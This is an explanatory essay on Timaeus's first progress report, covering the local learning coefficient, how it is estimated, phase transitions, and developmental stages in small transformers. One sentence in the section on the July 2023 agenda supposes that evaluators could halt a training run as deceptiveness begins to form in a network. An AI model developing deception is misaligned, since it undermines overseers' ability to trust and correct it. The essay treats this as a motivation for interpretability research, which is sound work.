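# Jesse Hoogland's progress report "Timaeus's First Four Months"

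## The report and the two questions it set out to answer

*Timaeus's First Four Months* is the first progress report from Timaeus, a small nonprofit that works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. Jesse Hoogland, the executive director of Timaeus, posted the report on the forum LessWrong on 28 February 2024, with Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel among his co-authors. Timaeus applies singular learning theory (SLT) to neural networks. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe founded SLT to deal with statistical models in which many different parameter settings give the same behaviour, as they do in neural networks.

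Much of the report lists papers, talks and events, but its core is a verdict on two initial doubts. The first was whether SLT is useful in deep learning at all. Watanabe had proved the main theorems over some twenty years, but in *Distilling Singular Learning Theory* (2023), an introduction for alignment researchers, Liam Carroll called the theory's bearing on modern deep learning "still speculative". Nobody knew whether anyone could estimate the theory's central quantities in networks large enough to matter, or whether its predictions held for realistic models, especially language models. The second doubt was whether the internal structure of networks forms in phase transitions, meaning abrupt reorganisations during learning. It was unclear how common these are and whether researchers could detect them.

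The authors concluded that their research had significantly reduced both doubts and that they were "substantially more confident in the research agenda". They were judging their own agenda in a post that also asked for funding, so their evidence deserves more weight than their conclusion. They expected only that enough of the important structure would form in discrete stages to make the approach viable, not that all structure would.

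### The agenda of July 2023

Both doubts go back to *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, which Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, Stan van Wingerden and the University of Melbourne mathematician Daniel Murfet published on 12 July 2023. Interpretability researchers try to work out what computations happen inside a neural network, usually by studying it after training. Hoogland and his co-authors proposed studying how those computations form during training, as an embryologist learns about an organism from the order in which its organs appear.

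Training usually means stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which makes many small adjustments to the parameters, each meant to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's errors. Researchers had noticed that the loss sometimes sits on a plateau and then drops, and that a recognisable mechanism can appear in the network at the drop. The agenda's two main examples were induction heads, components that let a language model continue a pattern from earlier in its input, and a toy network that represents more features than it has internal dimensions.

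Machine learning papers often call such episodes phase transitions based on little more than the shape of a curve. SLT defines phase transitions exactly, but for Bayesian inference rather than SGD. The agenda's central conjecture was that most of the episodes in the literature are phase transitions in the SLT sense. If that is right, the theory provides tools for finding transitions, including ones that are barely visible in the loss. Evaluators would know when and where to look inside a network, and in the best case could stop a training run as something like deceptiveness began to form.

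The authors also listed four ways in which the agenda could fail:

- Transitions might be too infrequent. A few large structures form abruptly and the network acquires nearly everything else gradually.
- They might be too frequent, with some part of the weights always in transition and no way to pick out the changes that matter.
- They might be too large, each involving most of the network, so that researchers have to reinterpret the whole model every time.
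- They might be too isolated, so that an account of each one never adds up to an account of the finished network.

They countered the worry about size with evidence that networks can train very well even when confined to a tiny subspace of their parameters, but they offered no such evidence on the other three worries. The February 2024 report addressed frequency but added little on size or isolation.

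The researchers planned to spend six months on sanity checks before building new tools. They would finish analysing the toy network, do the same for induction heads, then study a range of models, from vision to code, whose structure at the end of training was already known. In each they would detect the transitions, sort the weights by their role in them, and compare the result with the known structure. After that they expected to know whether the approach "has legs". The report came seven and a half months after the plan. It had results for the toy network and for a small language model that forms induction heads, but none for vision or code models.

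Timaeus launched on 22 October 2023, between the two documents. Its core team was Hoogland, van Wingerden and Gietelink Oldenziel, and it had a $142,000 grant through the funding platform Manifund. In the launch announcement, its founders said the strongest critique they knew of was that nobody had yet shown how common phase transitions are, or whether they make a good target for alignment work.

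### Counting the parameters that are almost as good

We can picture each possible setting of a network's parameters as a point on a map, with the loss as the height of the ground. A trained network sits near the bottom of a basin. Often we can change its parameters slightly in certain directions without changing the loss. This property is called degeneracy, and the local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, measures it.

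Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it by volume. Take a minimum of the loss and allow a small tolerance ε. Let V(ε) be the volume of the nearby parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks towards zero,

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

so λ is the rate at which the room for good solutions disappears as the standard tightens. (In some cases a power of log(1/ε) multiplies the right-hand side. The formula above is for "multiplicity 1", where it does not.)

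Lau and colleagues illustrate this with two loss landscapes, each with two parameters. In the first, the loss is w1² + w2², which is a round bowl. The parameters with loss below ε form a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1 and halving ε halves the volume.

In the second, the loss is w1²·w2⁴. This is zero along both axes, so the low-loss region is a cross with long arms. For a given w1, the loss stays below ε when |w2| is less than ε^(1/4)/√|w1|. Summing over w1 gives a volume roughly proportional to ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Halving the tolerance leaves 2^(−1/4), or about 84%, of the volume, and halving the volume requires cutting the tolerance sixteenfold. On a square from −1 to 1 in each direction, which has an area of 4, a tolerance of 0.0001 leaves an area of about 0.0003 in the bowl and about 0.76 in the cross.

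A lower λ therefore means more degeneracy and, in the theory's sense, a simpler model. According to Furman and Lau's *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024), specifying the parameters precisely enough to halve the error takes about λ extra bits, which is one bit for the bowl and a quarter of a bit for the cross.

For a bowl in d dimensions, λ is d/2, half the number of parameters, which is also the highest value it can take. The parameter count, the classical measure of a model's complexity, is therefore correct when there is no degeneracy and too high otherwise. Hoogland and van Wingerden argue in *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* (2023) that the flatness of the minimum, as usually measured by second derivatives, is not an adequate measure either. The functions w1⁴ + w2⁴ and w1²·w2⁴ both have second derivatives of zero at the origin, but λ is 1/2 for the first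 and 1/4 for the second. Nobody had calculated λ exactly for deep nonlinear networks, so researchers estimated it by sampling parameters around the trained ones.

### How a phase transition comes about

In SLT, learning is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution over all parameter settings, and each data sample shifts probability towards the settings that predicted it well. The updated distribution is the posterior. After n samples, the posterior weight of a parameter setting with average loss L is proportional to its prior weight times e^(−nL).

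This is enough for a rough derivation of the theory's main formula. Within a basin, settings whose loss is much more than 1/n above the bottom hardly count any more. By the volume law, those that do count fill a volume of about (1/n)^λ. The basin's share of the posterior is then roughly e^(−nL)·n^(−λ), where L is now the loss at the bottom. Taking minus the logarithm gives the leading terms of Watanabe's free energy formula:

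F ≈ n·L + λ·log n

A region with lower free energy F has a larger share of the posterior. (The logarithm is natural, and the proof requires advanced algebraic geometry.) The loss term grows in proportion to n, and the complexity term grows much more slowly. A simple region can therefore have a larger share than a better-fitting one when there is little data, but the better-fitting region always has the larger share once there is enough.

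Suppose region B's loss is 0.01 lower than region A's and its λ is 2 higher. Its better fit gives it an advantage of 0.01·n, and its extra complexity gives it a disadvantage of 2·log n. The two are equal when n = 200·log n, which is at about 1,460 samples.

| Samples (n) | Value of B's better fit | Cost of B's complexity | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5.0 | 12.4 | about 1,700 to 1 for A |
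| 1,000 | 10.0 | 13.8 | about 45 to 1 for A |
| 1,460 | 14.6 | 14.6 | even |
| 2,000 | 20.0 | 15.2 | about 120 to 1 for B |
| 3,000 | 30.0 | 16.0 | about 1.2 million to 1 for B |

This is a phase transition in the sense of SLT, because the posterior shifts suddenly from one region of parameter space to another as data accumulate, though the regions themselves do not change. Hoogland and van Wingerden compare the process to a receding sea whose water level is the tolerated loss. A highly degenerate, inaccurate solution is like a wide, shallow puddle that vanishes almost at once when the water drops to its floor.

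The example leaves out the formula's smaller terms, which depend partly on each region's prior probability. These terms matter here, since a handicap of 1 for region B would delay the switch by more than 100 samples. The formula is also accurate only for large n, while a transition happens at a particular finite n. One therefore has to check whether the formula predicts real transitions.

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) did so for an 18-parameter version of the toy network that squeezes six features into two dimensions. Its solutions are regular polygons. The pentagon has a loss of 0.069 and a λ of 7, while the hexagon has a loss of 0.048 and a λ of 8.5. They used the formula to predict a switch from pentagon to hexagon near 600 samples. When they sampled from the posterior, using ten datasets of each size,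 they found the switch between 600 and 700. Their method of telling the polygons apart became unreliable below about 400 samples, so the agreement covers only this one transition in one very small network.

### Why a training run is not a posterior

All of this concerns the posterior, but nobody trains a large network by computing one, because the computation is infeasible. An SGD run is a single point moving through the loss landscape, whereas a posterior covers the whole landscape. Training time is measured in steps, which often reuse the same data, so it doesn't correspond directly to n in the formula, which is the number of samples. SGD also has to cross any loss barrier between two regions, while the posterior can shift from one to the other however high the barrier is.

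The July 2023 agenda acknowledged this, noting that a training run is roughly like an individual particle, and that physics has no phase transitions of an individual particle. Its reason for expecting a connection anyway was that both processes depend on the same landscape.

In the toy network, the connection held only in part. The polygons that dominate the posterior also account for the plateaus in SGD training. But Chen and colleagues saw no run go from pentagon to hexagon, even though they trained on 1,000 samples, more than the posterior needs to move to the hexagon. They thought this jump might happen with a low probability per step. They accepted that neither kind of transition has to imply the other, and proposed a weaker, one-way link, the "Bayesian antecedent hypothesis", which says that when a training run jumps between two solutions, the posterior has a transition between the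 same two at some sample size. The main thing that could rule out such a posterior transition is a training jump to a lower λ. Every jump they saw raised the estimated λ, although the full analysis was inconclusive for two of them.

One way to test the hypothesis in bigger networks is to estimate λ before and after a jump and see whether it rises. A rise would support the hypothesis but not prove it. Under Timaeus's founding announcement, a commenter objected that an S-shaped loss curve may be unrelated to minima of any energy, since a network that learns several components together can also produce one. A researcher on the toy-network study replied that Bayesian phase transitions were not yet established in networks beyond toy size, but that there was reason to be fairly confident they exist.

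Theorists have since closed part of the gap. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) modelled long SGD runs as diffusion through a porous material. They concluded that, with reasonable training settings, a run settles locally into a softened version of the posterior, limited to the regions it can reach. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) notes that there is little prior reason to expect SGD to favour degenerate solutions. It analyses a related algorithm with added noise and finds a pull towards these solutions at small learning rates, but the result does not cover the many networks whose activation functions have kinks.

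The general link is still a conjecture (*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, 2026), so the case for using SLT on trained networks has been mostly practical. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) notes that SGD need not find the parameters most probable under the posterior, but that experimenters have found the theory a useful guide. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) likewise treat the Bayesian process as an analogy for deciding where to look.

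The February 2024 report had already changed one term to reflect this difference. It described transitions in small transformers that were consistent with the Bayesian kind but not necessarily fast when measured in SGD steps. It no longer called these phase transitions and instead used "developmental stages", a term borrowed from biology.

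## Estimating the local learning coefficient in neural networks

To look for developmental stages with the LLC, Timaeus had to be able to measure it in real networks. In February 2024, it reported that researchers could now estimate the LLC accurately in deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters, and it saw a "good chance" that the method would scale usefully to much larger nonlinear models.

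### From a trained network to a number

To estimate the LLC, Lau and colleagues perturb the trained network at random and record how much its loss rises. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Take the trained parameters w* and record the training loss there.
2. Move the parameters by a small step with three parts: a push downhill on the loss, a pull back towards w*, and random noise. This is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), and each step uses only a small batch of the training data.
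3. Repeat this thousands of times, and discard the early steps, before the loss has levelled off.
4. Average the loss over the remaining steps, subtract the loss at w*, and multiply by nβ, where n is the number of training samples and β is a constant explained below.

As a formula,

λ̂ = nβ · (average sampled loss − loss at w*)

Suppose a network has a loss of 0.500 after training on a million samples, and the sampled parameters have an average loss of 0.501. With the usual β, nβ is about 72,400, so the estimate is about 72.

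The volume law shows why this works. The sampler visits a parameter setting with loss ε above the minimum with probability proportional to e^(−nβε). The volume of settings within ε of the minimum loss scales as ε^λ, so the density of volume at ε scales as ε^(λ−1). Averaging ε with the product of these two factors as the weight gives exactly λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives λ. A degenerate basin has a lot of volume near the minimum loss, so the loss rises little during sampling and the estimate is small.

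The constant β is an inverse temperature. At β = 1 the sampler draws from the ordinary posterior, and a smaller β lets it reach points with higher loss. Lau and colleagues set β to 1/log n, which is about 0.07 for a million data points. Watanabe had proved that at this temperature the average of n times the loss matches the leading terms of the free energy, n·L + λ·log n. The estimator is therefore unbiased in the limit of large n if the sampling is exact.

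A second constant, γ, sets the strength of the pull towards w*. Without the pull, the sampler could drift into another basin, and the result would no longer be local. But the pull also distorts the measurement. In a direction where the loss is hw²/2, it reduces that direction's contribution to λ̂ from 1/2 to 1/2 · nβh/(nβh + γ). γ and n therefore determine how small h must be for a direction to count as flat. With γ = 1 and a million samples, a direction with h = 0.001 still contributes 99% of its full amount, while one with h = 0.00001 contributes 42%.

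Older samplers need the gradient over the whole dataset at every step, which is far too slow for modern datasets. An SGLD step takes about as much compute as an ordinary training step. But nobody has proved that SGLD samples from the right distribution here, so Watanabe's guarantee no longer applies and the estimates had to be checked against known answers.

### The check against exact values

The original 2023 version of the paper by Lau and colleagues contained little of this evidence. According to Furman and Lau, it recovered the true value only in toy models with two parameters, and showed that repeated runs gave similar estimates for models of about 2 million parameters. Similar estimates can still be inaccurate, because a sampler that always stops too early will underestimate λ by about the same amount each time. Lau and colleagues had presented their number as a complexity measure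 inspired by the learning coefficient, not as an accurate estimate of it. The progress report cites both papers for the 100-million-parameter result, but the evidence is in Furman and Lau's paper of February 2024.

Furman and Lau first tested whether SGLD's small batches distort the LLC estimate. They took a nonlinear network with ten inputs, ten outputs and two hidden layers of twenty neurons, and estimated its LLC with SGLD and with an older sampler that uses the full dataset and corrects its own numerical errors. The two samplers agreed almost exactly on datasets of 100 to 100,000 points, and SGLD was much faster on the large ones. This is good evidence that small batches don't distort the estimate in a network of under 1,000 parameters, but it doesn't test the rest of the method, because both samplers used the same formula.

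To compare their estimates with true values, they used deep linear networks, for which Miki Aoyagi had recently derived the exact learning coefficient at any depth and width. Each layer of such a network only multiplies its input by a matrix, so the whole network can compute only what a single matrix could, but its loss landscape is highly degenerate. For instance, a network with one weight in each of two layers computes w2·w1·x, and every pair of weights whose product is 6 gives the function 6x. These pairs form a curve, along which λ is 1/2 instead of the 1 that two parameters would give at the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss.

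Furman and Lau generated random networks in six size classes, from about 1,000 to about 100 million parameters. The largest had up to 40 layers. They report 54 networks in the top class and 93 to 100 in each of the others, with some runs lost because the sampler became numerically unstable. The estimates followed Aoyagi's values across the whole range, including when Furman and Lau first trained the network by SGD and measured the LLC at the resulting solution, as is necessary in practice.

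Furman and Lau then tested the estimated LLC on a symmetry of networks with the common ReLU activation. Dividing the weights of one layer by a constant and multiplying those of the next by the same constant doesn't change the network's output, but it does change some measures of flatness, which had discredited them. The estimated LLC stayed the same as Furman and Lau varied the constant over eight orders of magnitude. However, they had to adjust the sampler's step sizes by hand to match each rescaling, which is impossible in a network whose symmetries are unknown.

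The main comparison is between two quantities that may differ. Aoyagi's formula gives the global learning coefficient, which is the lowest LLC among all the optimal parameter settings. Furman and Lau estimated the LLC at one randomly chosen optimal setting, where the true value may be higher. They expected the two values to be close but said they did not know whether they were. An estimate could therefore match the formula's value but be lower than the true LLC at that setting.

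A larger gap is that nobody knows the true local learning coefficient of any deep nonlinear network, including any language model. Furman and Lau said that closing this gap would take substantial new mathematics. Lau and colleagues accept that they cannot calibrate their estimates for ResNet18, a standard image classifier, and recommend comparing estimates between models that differ in only one respect. Timaeus's claim covered only deep linear networks, and the evidence supports that claim fairly well.

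### Transitions in deep linear networks

The report also claimed that changes in the LLC "predict phase transitions" in deep linear networks, citing Furman and Lau. Furman and Lau trained networks to imitate a fixed linear map that multiplies five inputs by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. When the initial weights are very small, such a network learns the map in pieces. It stays for a while near a saddle point of the loss, where it handles only some of the five directions, then the loss drops and it moves to a saddle where it handles more.

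The usual estimator is unsuitable at a saddle because the sampler can reach lower losses nearby, which can make the estimate negative. Furman and Lau therefore replaced the correct answers in the training data with the network's current outputs, so that its current parameters were optimal. They repeated the measurement at intervals during training, and the estimated LLC rose whenever the loss dropped.

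Furman and Lau concluded that the estimate can "quickly detect" a move to a new saddle, but added that deep linear networks don't require it because the moves are plainly visible in the loss. So the report's claim holds if "predict" means that changes in the LLC accompany transitions. Furman and Lau did not try to forecast transitions or sample the full posterior to check for a matching one, though one would expect the loss to fall and the LLC to rise if it exists.

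### From 100 million parameters to billions

In February 2025, a year after the progress report, Timaeus announced that it had scaled LLC estimation to models with billions of parameters, "eliminating our main concerns around tractability". It had mainly worried that larger models would need too many samples to be practical, but a few hundred samples from a handful of separate runs often gave consistent measurements, which Timaeus called "a remarkable empirical fact". Sampling needs more memory than training, but the usual methods of spreading a model over many processors kept this manageable.

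This claim is about efficiency and consistency. At that size, there is no known true value to compare the estimates with. Timaeus did not name the models or give the measurements in its account of the scaling work. It said it had not yet established whether the techniques would work on frontier models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

In July 2025, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) published more detailed evidence in *From Global to Local*, comparing five samplers on deep linear networks with 100,000 to 100 million parameters. They measured each sampler's relative error, which is the true LLC minus the estimate, divided by the true LLC. Every sampler had an average error close to zero at some step size, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD runs broke down at those step sizes. Two variants that adapt the step size for each parameter, one based on the optimiser RMSProp and the other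 on Adam, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes.

They also calculated an order-preservation rate, the share of pairs of networks that a sampler ranks correctly by LLC. For most uses this rate matters more than the error, because researchers usually want to know whether the LLC went up or down. The adaptive samplers again did better over a wider range of step sizes. They began to rank networks correctly at step sizes too small to give accurate LLC values, so an LLC curve can rise and fall in the right places even when its values are wrong.

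Hitchcock and Hoogland preferred the RMSProp version, partly because it returns absurd values or none at all when its step size is too large, whereas plain SGLD can return a plausible but wrong number. They also found that RMSProp gave consistent LLC curves over training in a small four-layer language model, while plain SGLD did not.

In a 2026 revision, Hitchcock and Hoogland addressed the gap between global and local values by using new mathematical results to calculate the exact LLC at particular optimal settings, including some where it is above the minimum. The errors depended on how degenerate the point was. Plain SGLD consistently underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate settings but was accurate at typical ones. The adaptive samplers systematically overestimated it at typical settings, and they had no explanation for this. They could compare estimates with exact values only in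 networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, because the exact calculation is infeasible in larger ones. If the error also depends on degeneracy in larger networks, some of the change in an LLC curve could come from the sampler's error changing as the network becomes less degenerate.

No one has a theory of why the sampling works, either. The standard proofs that SGLD converges require the gradient of the loss to grow at most linearly with distance from the solution. In a deep linear network with M layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2M, so the gradient grows faster than linearly whenever there is more than one layer. Researchers have proved that a close relative of SGLD diverges under such conditions. Hitchcock and Hoogland list explaining the success of local sampling as an open problem.

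### Skalse's criticism of the theory

The progress report also linked to a criticism of SLT itself. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) was sceptical of how much the theory explains, especially about generalisation, meaning performance on data the network has not seen.

SLT does have a theorem about this. Watanabe proved that the expected error of a Bayesian learner on new data is approximately

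L0 + λ/n

where L0 is the lowest loss the model can reach. If the formula held at such sizes, a network with a million parameters and no degeneracy would have a λ of 500,000, which adds 0.5 to the error after a million samples. With a λ of 5,000 the addition is only 0.005. Degeneracy could therefore explain how a network with so many parameters avoids overfitting.

The dispute is over why λ should be low for the functions people want networks to learn. One example in the discussion was a model with 15 parameters that learns polynomials of degree four, which have only five coefficients. SLT applies to this model, but as Murfet understood the objection, one can build models of this kind in which a function that looks simple has a higher LLC than one that looks complicated. Under SLT, such a model would favour the complicated function.

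Murfet agreed that such models exist. He thought the LLC was related to, but different from, Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. Kolmogorov complexity is a property of the function itself, whereas the LLC measures how much more information is needed to refine an almost correct parameter setting within a particular model. The same function may therefore have a different LLC in another model.

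Furman and Lau later constructed an extreme case. Their model has one parameter w between 0 and 1 and computes w⁸·f1 + (1 − w⁸)·f2, where f1 returns its input and f2 is a random lookup table. The LLC is 1/2 for f1 and 1/16 for f2, so a Bayesian learner is biased towards the lookup table. They concluded that a preference for low LLC cannot by itself explain why neural networks tend to learn simple functions. But they found their example contrived, and the parameters of a real network seemed to them more like source code than tuning constants. They conjectured that for such models the LLC may not depend much on the choice of model.

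Accurate estimation therefore does not answer Skalse's objection. A perfect measurement of λ would show how complex a solution is for a given network, but not why the solutions with low λ are the useful ones. Estimates do let researchers check whether low λ and usefulness go together in practice. Lau and colleagues found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each gave ResNet18 a lower estimated LLC and a higher test accuracy. This fits the hopes for SLT, but it is a correlation in one type of network on one image dataset.

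Other critics have focused on the amount of data. In the discussion of Skalse's essay, Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, acknowledged a gap between what SLT currently says and what most people want to know, such as how well a model generalises from a finite sample. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* goes further and argues that the theory's predictions are exact only with unlimited data, and that in models with very many parameters the errors at realistic sample sizes could be enormous. The estimator has the same problem. The sampler explores losses about λ/(nβ) above the minimum, where a slightly curved direction can look just like a flat one. In the limit that Watanabe's theorems describe, only the flat direction would lower λ.

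## Looking for stages in the training of small transformers

The report's second doubt was whether networks form their structure in transitions that researchers can detect. The evidence on this question came from the toy network whose solutions are polygons and from two small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models.

### Polygons with a known complexity

Chen and colleagues could calculate quantities in the toy network that researchers have to estimate in larger ones. The network is trained to reconstruct six features from two numbers, with only one feature nonzero at a time. Each feature has three of the network's 18 parameters. Two define an arrow in the plane, and the third is a bias, a constant added to the feature's output. Chen and colleagues derived an exact formula for the loss and proved that its slope is zero in every direction when the arrows form certain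 regular polygons.

We can then find the LLCs of the pentagon and the hexagon by counting free directions. Rotating all the arrows of the hexagon together leaves the loss unchanged, so one of the 18 directions is free and λ is 17/2, or 8.5. In the pentagon, the sixth arrow can be any sufficiently short vector and its bias can take any negative value. This frees three more directions, so λ is 7.

Chen and colleagues trained the network by SGD, starting some runs near a high-loss square, to see as many jumps as possible, and 400 others at random draws from the posterior for 100 samples. The loss plateaued at the values they had calculated for the polygons and their variants. One jump went from the pentagon to a variant that always outputs 1/12 for the sixth feature instead of zero. Each feature is active one time in six and averages 1/2 when active, so 1/12 is the best constant guess. The jump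 lowers the loss from 0.069 to 0.062. It also raises λ from 7 to 8.5, because the sixth arrow and its bias are no longer free.

Chen and colleagues call the pattern of falling loss and rising LLC "opposing staircases". Their LLC estimates for the most degenerate solutions were negative unless they tuned the sampler further, but the estimates were still in the right order. The LLC therefore detected the transitions in this network, though they were also visible in the loss. Transformers are a harder test, because their loss often falls without obvious plateaus.

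### Dividing two training runs into stages

For transformers, the report relied on *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (February 2024). This was the first version of *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* by Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025). A model learns in context when it improves at a task by using examples in its input, without any change to its weights.

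One of the two models was a language model with about 3 million parameters. It had two layers of attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and no other processing layers. Earlier researchers had found induction heads in models of this design. The other model was a transformer with about 50,000 parameters that learned to do linear regression from examples in its input. The first version covered one training run of the language model and five of the regression model.

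Hoogland and colleagues saved each model at intervals during training and estimated the LLC at every checkpoint. They smoothed the resulting curve, calculated its slope against the logarithm of the training step, and put a stage boundary wherever the slope was zero or nearly zero. The boundaries depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the use of the logarithm and the tolerance for "nearly zero". Once researchers have fixed these, they can find the boundaries automatically, without knowing what the network is learning. Hoogland and colleagues then looked for changes in behaviour and internal structure to match each stage.

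The language model had five stages:

| Stage | Last step | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Bigrams (which token tends to follow the current one) |
| LM2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common n-grams (longer sequences of tokens) |
| LM3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
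| LM5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing found |

Near the end of LM1, the model's predictions came closest to the frequencies of token pairs in the data (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Until then, deleting the model's information about word order barely changed the loss. From LM2 onwards, deleting it raised the loss, as one would expect, since a model needs word order to learn sequences of three or four tokens.

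The heads that appear in LM3 and LM4 work together as an induction circuit. Suppose the name "Dursley" consists of the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". A previous-token head in the first layer records at the position of "urs" that "D" came before it. When "D" appears again, an induction head in the second layer finds that position and predicts "urs". In LM4, two second-layer heads scored higher on this kind of attention, and the model became better at predicting tokens late in a text than early in it.

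The stages match the changes well, but not exactly. The scores of the previous-token heads rose through both LM3 and LM4, and the heads that later formed the circuit had begun to read each other's output in LM2. Hoogland and colleagues also trained a one-layer model, which, like the two-layer model, learned bigrams and began to use word order by step 900. But step 900 was the second boundary in the one-layer model, whose LLC curve had an extra boundary at about step 400. The LLC then fell, which they did not investigate closely.

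In each sequence, the regression model receives example pairs of inputs and outputs that follow a new linear rule plus noise, and has to predict the output for a new input. During the first 1,000 steps, the model learned to ignore the examples and predict roughly zero, the average answer. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000, it learned to use the examples, and the LLC rose by 149.

The LLC then fell by 12.3 up to step 126,000 and by another 44.1 between then and step 320,000, although the loss kept improving slightly. In this period, many weights in the layers that rescale the model's internal signals shrank to zero, which made the model insensitive to many other parameters. This would lower the LLC, and Hoogland and colleagues think it explains part of the fall. The model also got worse on unusually large inputs as it improved on typical ones. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change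 in the last 180,000 steps.

The evidence for the stages comes from the match between their boundaries and independent measures, since the boundaries alone prove little. Any curve that rises, falls and rises again has two turning points, so two of the language model's four boundaries were inevitable once the LLC fell in LM3. The other two are pauses in a rise, and whether a pause counts as a boundary can depend on the tolerance. The match is more persuasive for the language model, because its score for induction heads came from earlier research and its boundaries are hard to see in the loss. In the regression model, the first two boundaries are clear in the loss, so the LLC added only the later ones.

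### From phase transitions to developmental stages

These stages are long; the regression model's fourth took 194,000 steps, or 39% of the run. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a 2024 post that accompanied the paper, acknowledges that realistic models do not fit the picture from the toy network, in which training moves from one critical point to another. Their loss doesn't pass through a series of plateaus, and its gradient never comes close to zero. This is why Hoogland and his co-authors switched to "developmental stages", separated by milestones.

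This was a concession, because the July 2023 conjecture was about abrupt episodes and phase transitions in the exact sense of SLT. The claim about transformers no longer includes abruptness, and its link to the posterior isn't established, because nobody sampled a transformer's posterior to look for a matching transition. The remaining claim is that training has distinguishable periods and that a quantity from SLT helps to find them. This is enough for the practical aim of knowing when to look inside a network, but the theory gives less of a guarantee that these periods are the important ones.

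The companion post nevertheless concludes that the stages validate "a major prediction of SLT". That is too strong, because the leading terms of the free energy formula, n·L + λ·log n, don't predict all of them. In LM3, both the loss and the LLC fell. A region with lower loss and lower λ has lower free energy at every sample size, so the posterior would favor it throughout rather than switch to it from the other region. Loss and LLC also both fell in the regression model's third and fourth stages. For these three of the ten stages, the leading terms therefore don't predict the matching Bayesian transition that Chen and colleagues' antecedent hypothesis requires. The formula's smaller terms could still produce one, but nobody has shown that they do.

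Another problem is that SLT defines the LLC at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training is usually not at one. The post calls applying the estimator there "a slight sleight of hand". It conjectures that the model is at a critical point if one counts only part of the data, and that the LLC curve reflects this. The estimates were stable as long as the sampler stayed close enough to the trained parameters, and the curves showed changes that other measures confirmed. But it is still an open problem why the method works away from a minimum and what exactly it measures there.

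### Trajectory PCA

The LLC describes the loss landscape around a model. The first version of the paper also used trajectory PCA, also called "essential dynamics", which follows the model's outputs. Hoogland claimed that this method can discover emergent behaviours.

Researchers record all of the model's outputs on a fixed set of inputs at every checkpoint, which gives one very long list of numbers per checkpoint. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the few directions in which these lists vary most. Plotting the checkpoints along those directions shows the whole training run as a curve.

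In both transformers, the curve seemed to swing around a few centres. Hoogland and his co-authors looked for these by fitting a circle to the curve at each point and tracing how the circle's centre moved. A sharp corner in the centre's path means that the curve is circling a particular point for a while. If the corner appeared at the same time and at the same coordinates in several projections, they called that point a "form". They could then translate it back into a set of outputs and try to interpret it.

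They found two forms in the language model and interpreted one as word completion (the expectation that the next token begins with a space) and the other as the induction mechanism. If the interpretation is right, the second is notable because nothing in the method refers to induction.

PCA produces smooth, looping curves even from a random walk in many dimensions, where the first component alone accounts for about 61% of the variance. The low-dimensional picture in the companion post preserves about 70%, so that figure is not in itself a sign of structure. Requiring the corners to agree across projections guards against some artefacts. But two interpreted points are weak evidence for a general claim about discovery, especially since one is a mechanism the researchers already expected to find. The post described the study of forms as in its early days and in need of "many more sanity checks".

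### What the authors changed by 2025

The paper's later titles no longer mention in-context learning. In 2024 Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues presented a workshop version, *Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers*, whose abstract mentions the LLC but not trajectory PCA. A later revision was titled *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. The final version, from August 2025, has "and" in place of "Drives".

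The one-word change fits the paper's content. In the final version, Hoogland and colleagues call their evidence for a link between degeneracy and development "suggestive" and leave establishing a causal connection to future work. They found that the LLC and the network's structure change at about the same time, which would also happen if structural changes caused the changes in degeneracy, or if something else caused both.

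They also dropped trajectory PCA. The final version has no section on it, even in its long appendices, though it does cite earlier work on how difficult it is to probe a loss landscape with such methods. Along with trajectory PCA, they dropped the forms, which the companion post had presented as a path to a better theory of milestones.

The evidence for the stages themselves became stronger. Hoogland and colleagues now had five runs of the language model, with different initial weights and data orders. The first four stages appeared in all five runs. In three of them the last stage split in two, but late LLC estimates are noisy, and the researchers drew no conclusion from the split. The five regression runs varied very little. So the stages are not an accident of one run, although each set of runs used a single architecture and a single kind of data.

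For the regression model, the final version also compares the LLC with curvature, measured by the second derivatives of the loss. The two often moved in different directions. From about step 20,000 the curvature fell while the LLC was still rising, and from about step 120,000 it rose while the LLC was falling. The curvature measures revealed only one of the four stage boundaries. This shows that the LLC doesn't just measure curvature. It is weaker evidence that the LLC is the better measure, because the boundaries were defined using the LLC.

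The falling LLC is still unexplained. The companion post described such stages as a kind of compression, in which the model discards information and moves to a simpler method that works equally well, but added that LM3 "remains mysterious". Hoogland and colleagues point out that lowering λ at constant loss would also lower the free energy. But an ideal Bayesian learner would be unlikely to reach the more complex of two equally good solutions first. They suggest that the stages may come from a difference between Bayesian inference and gradient-based training, and call a full theoretical account an open problem.

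### A solution that appears and then disappears

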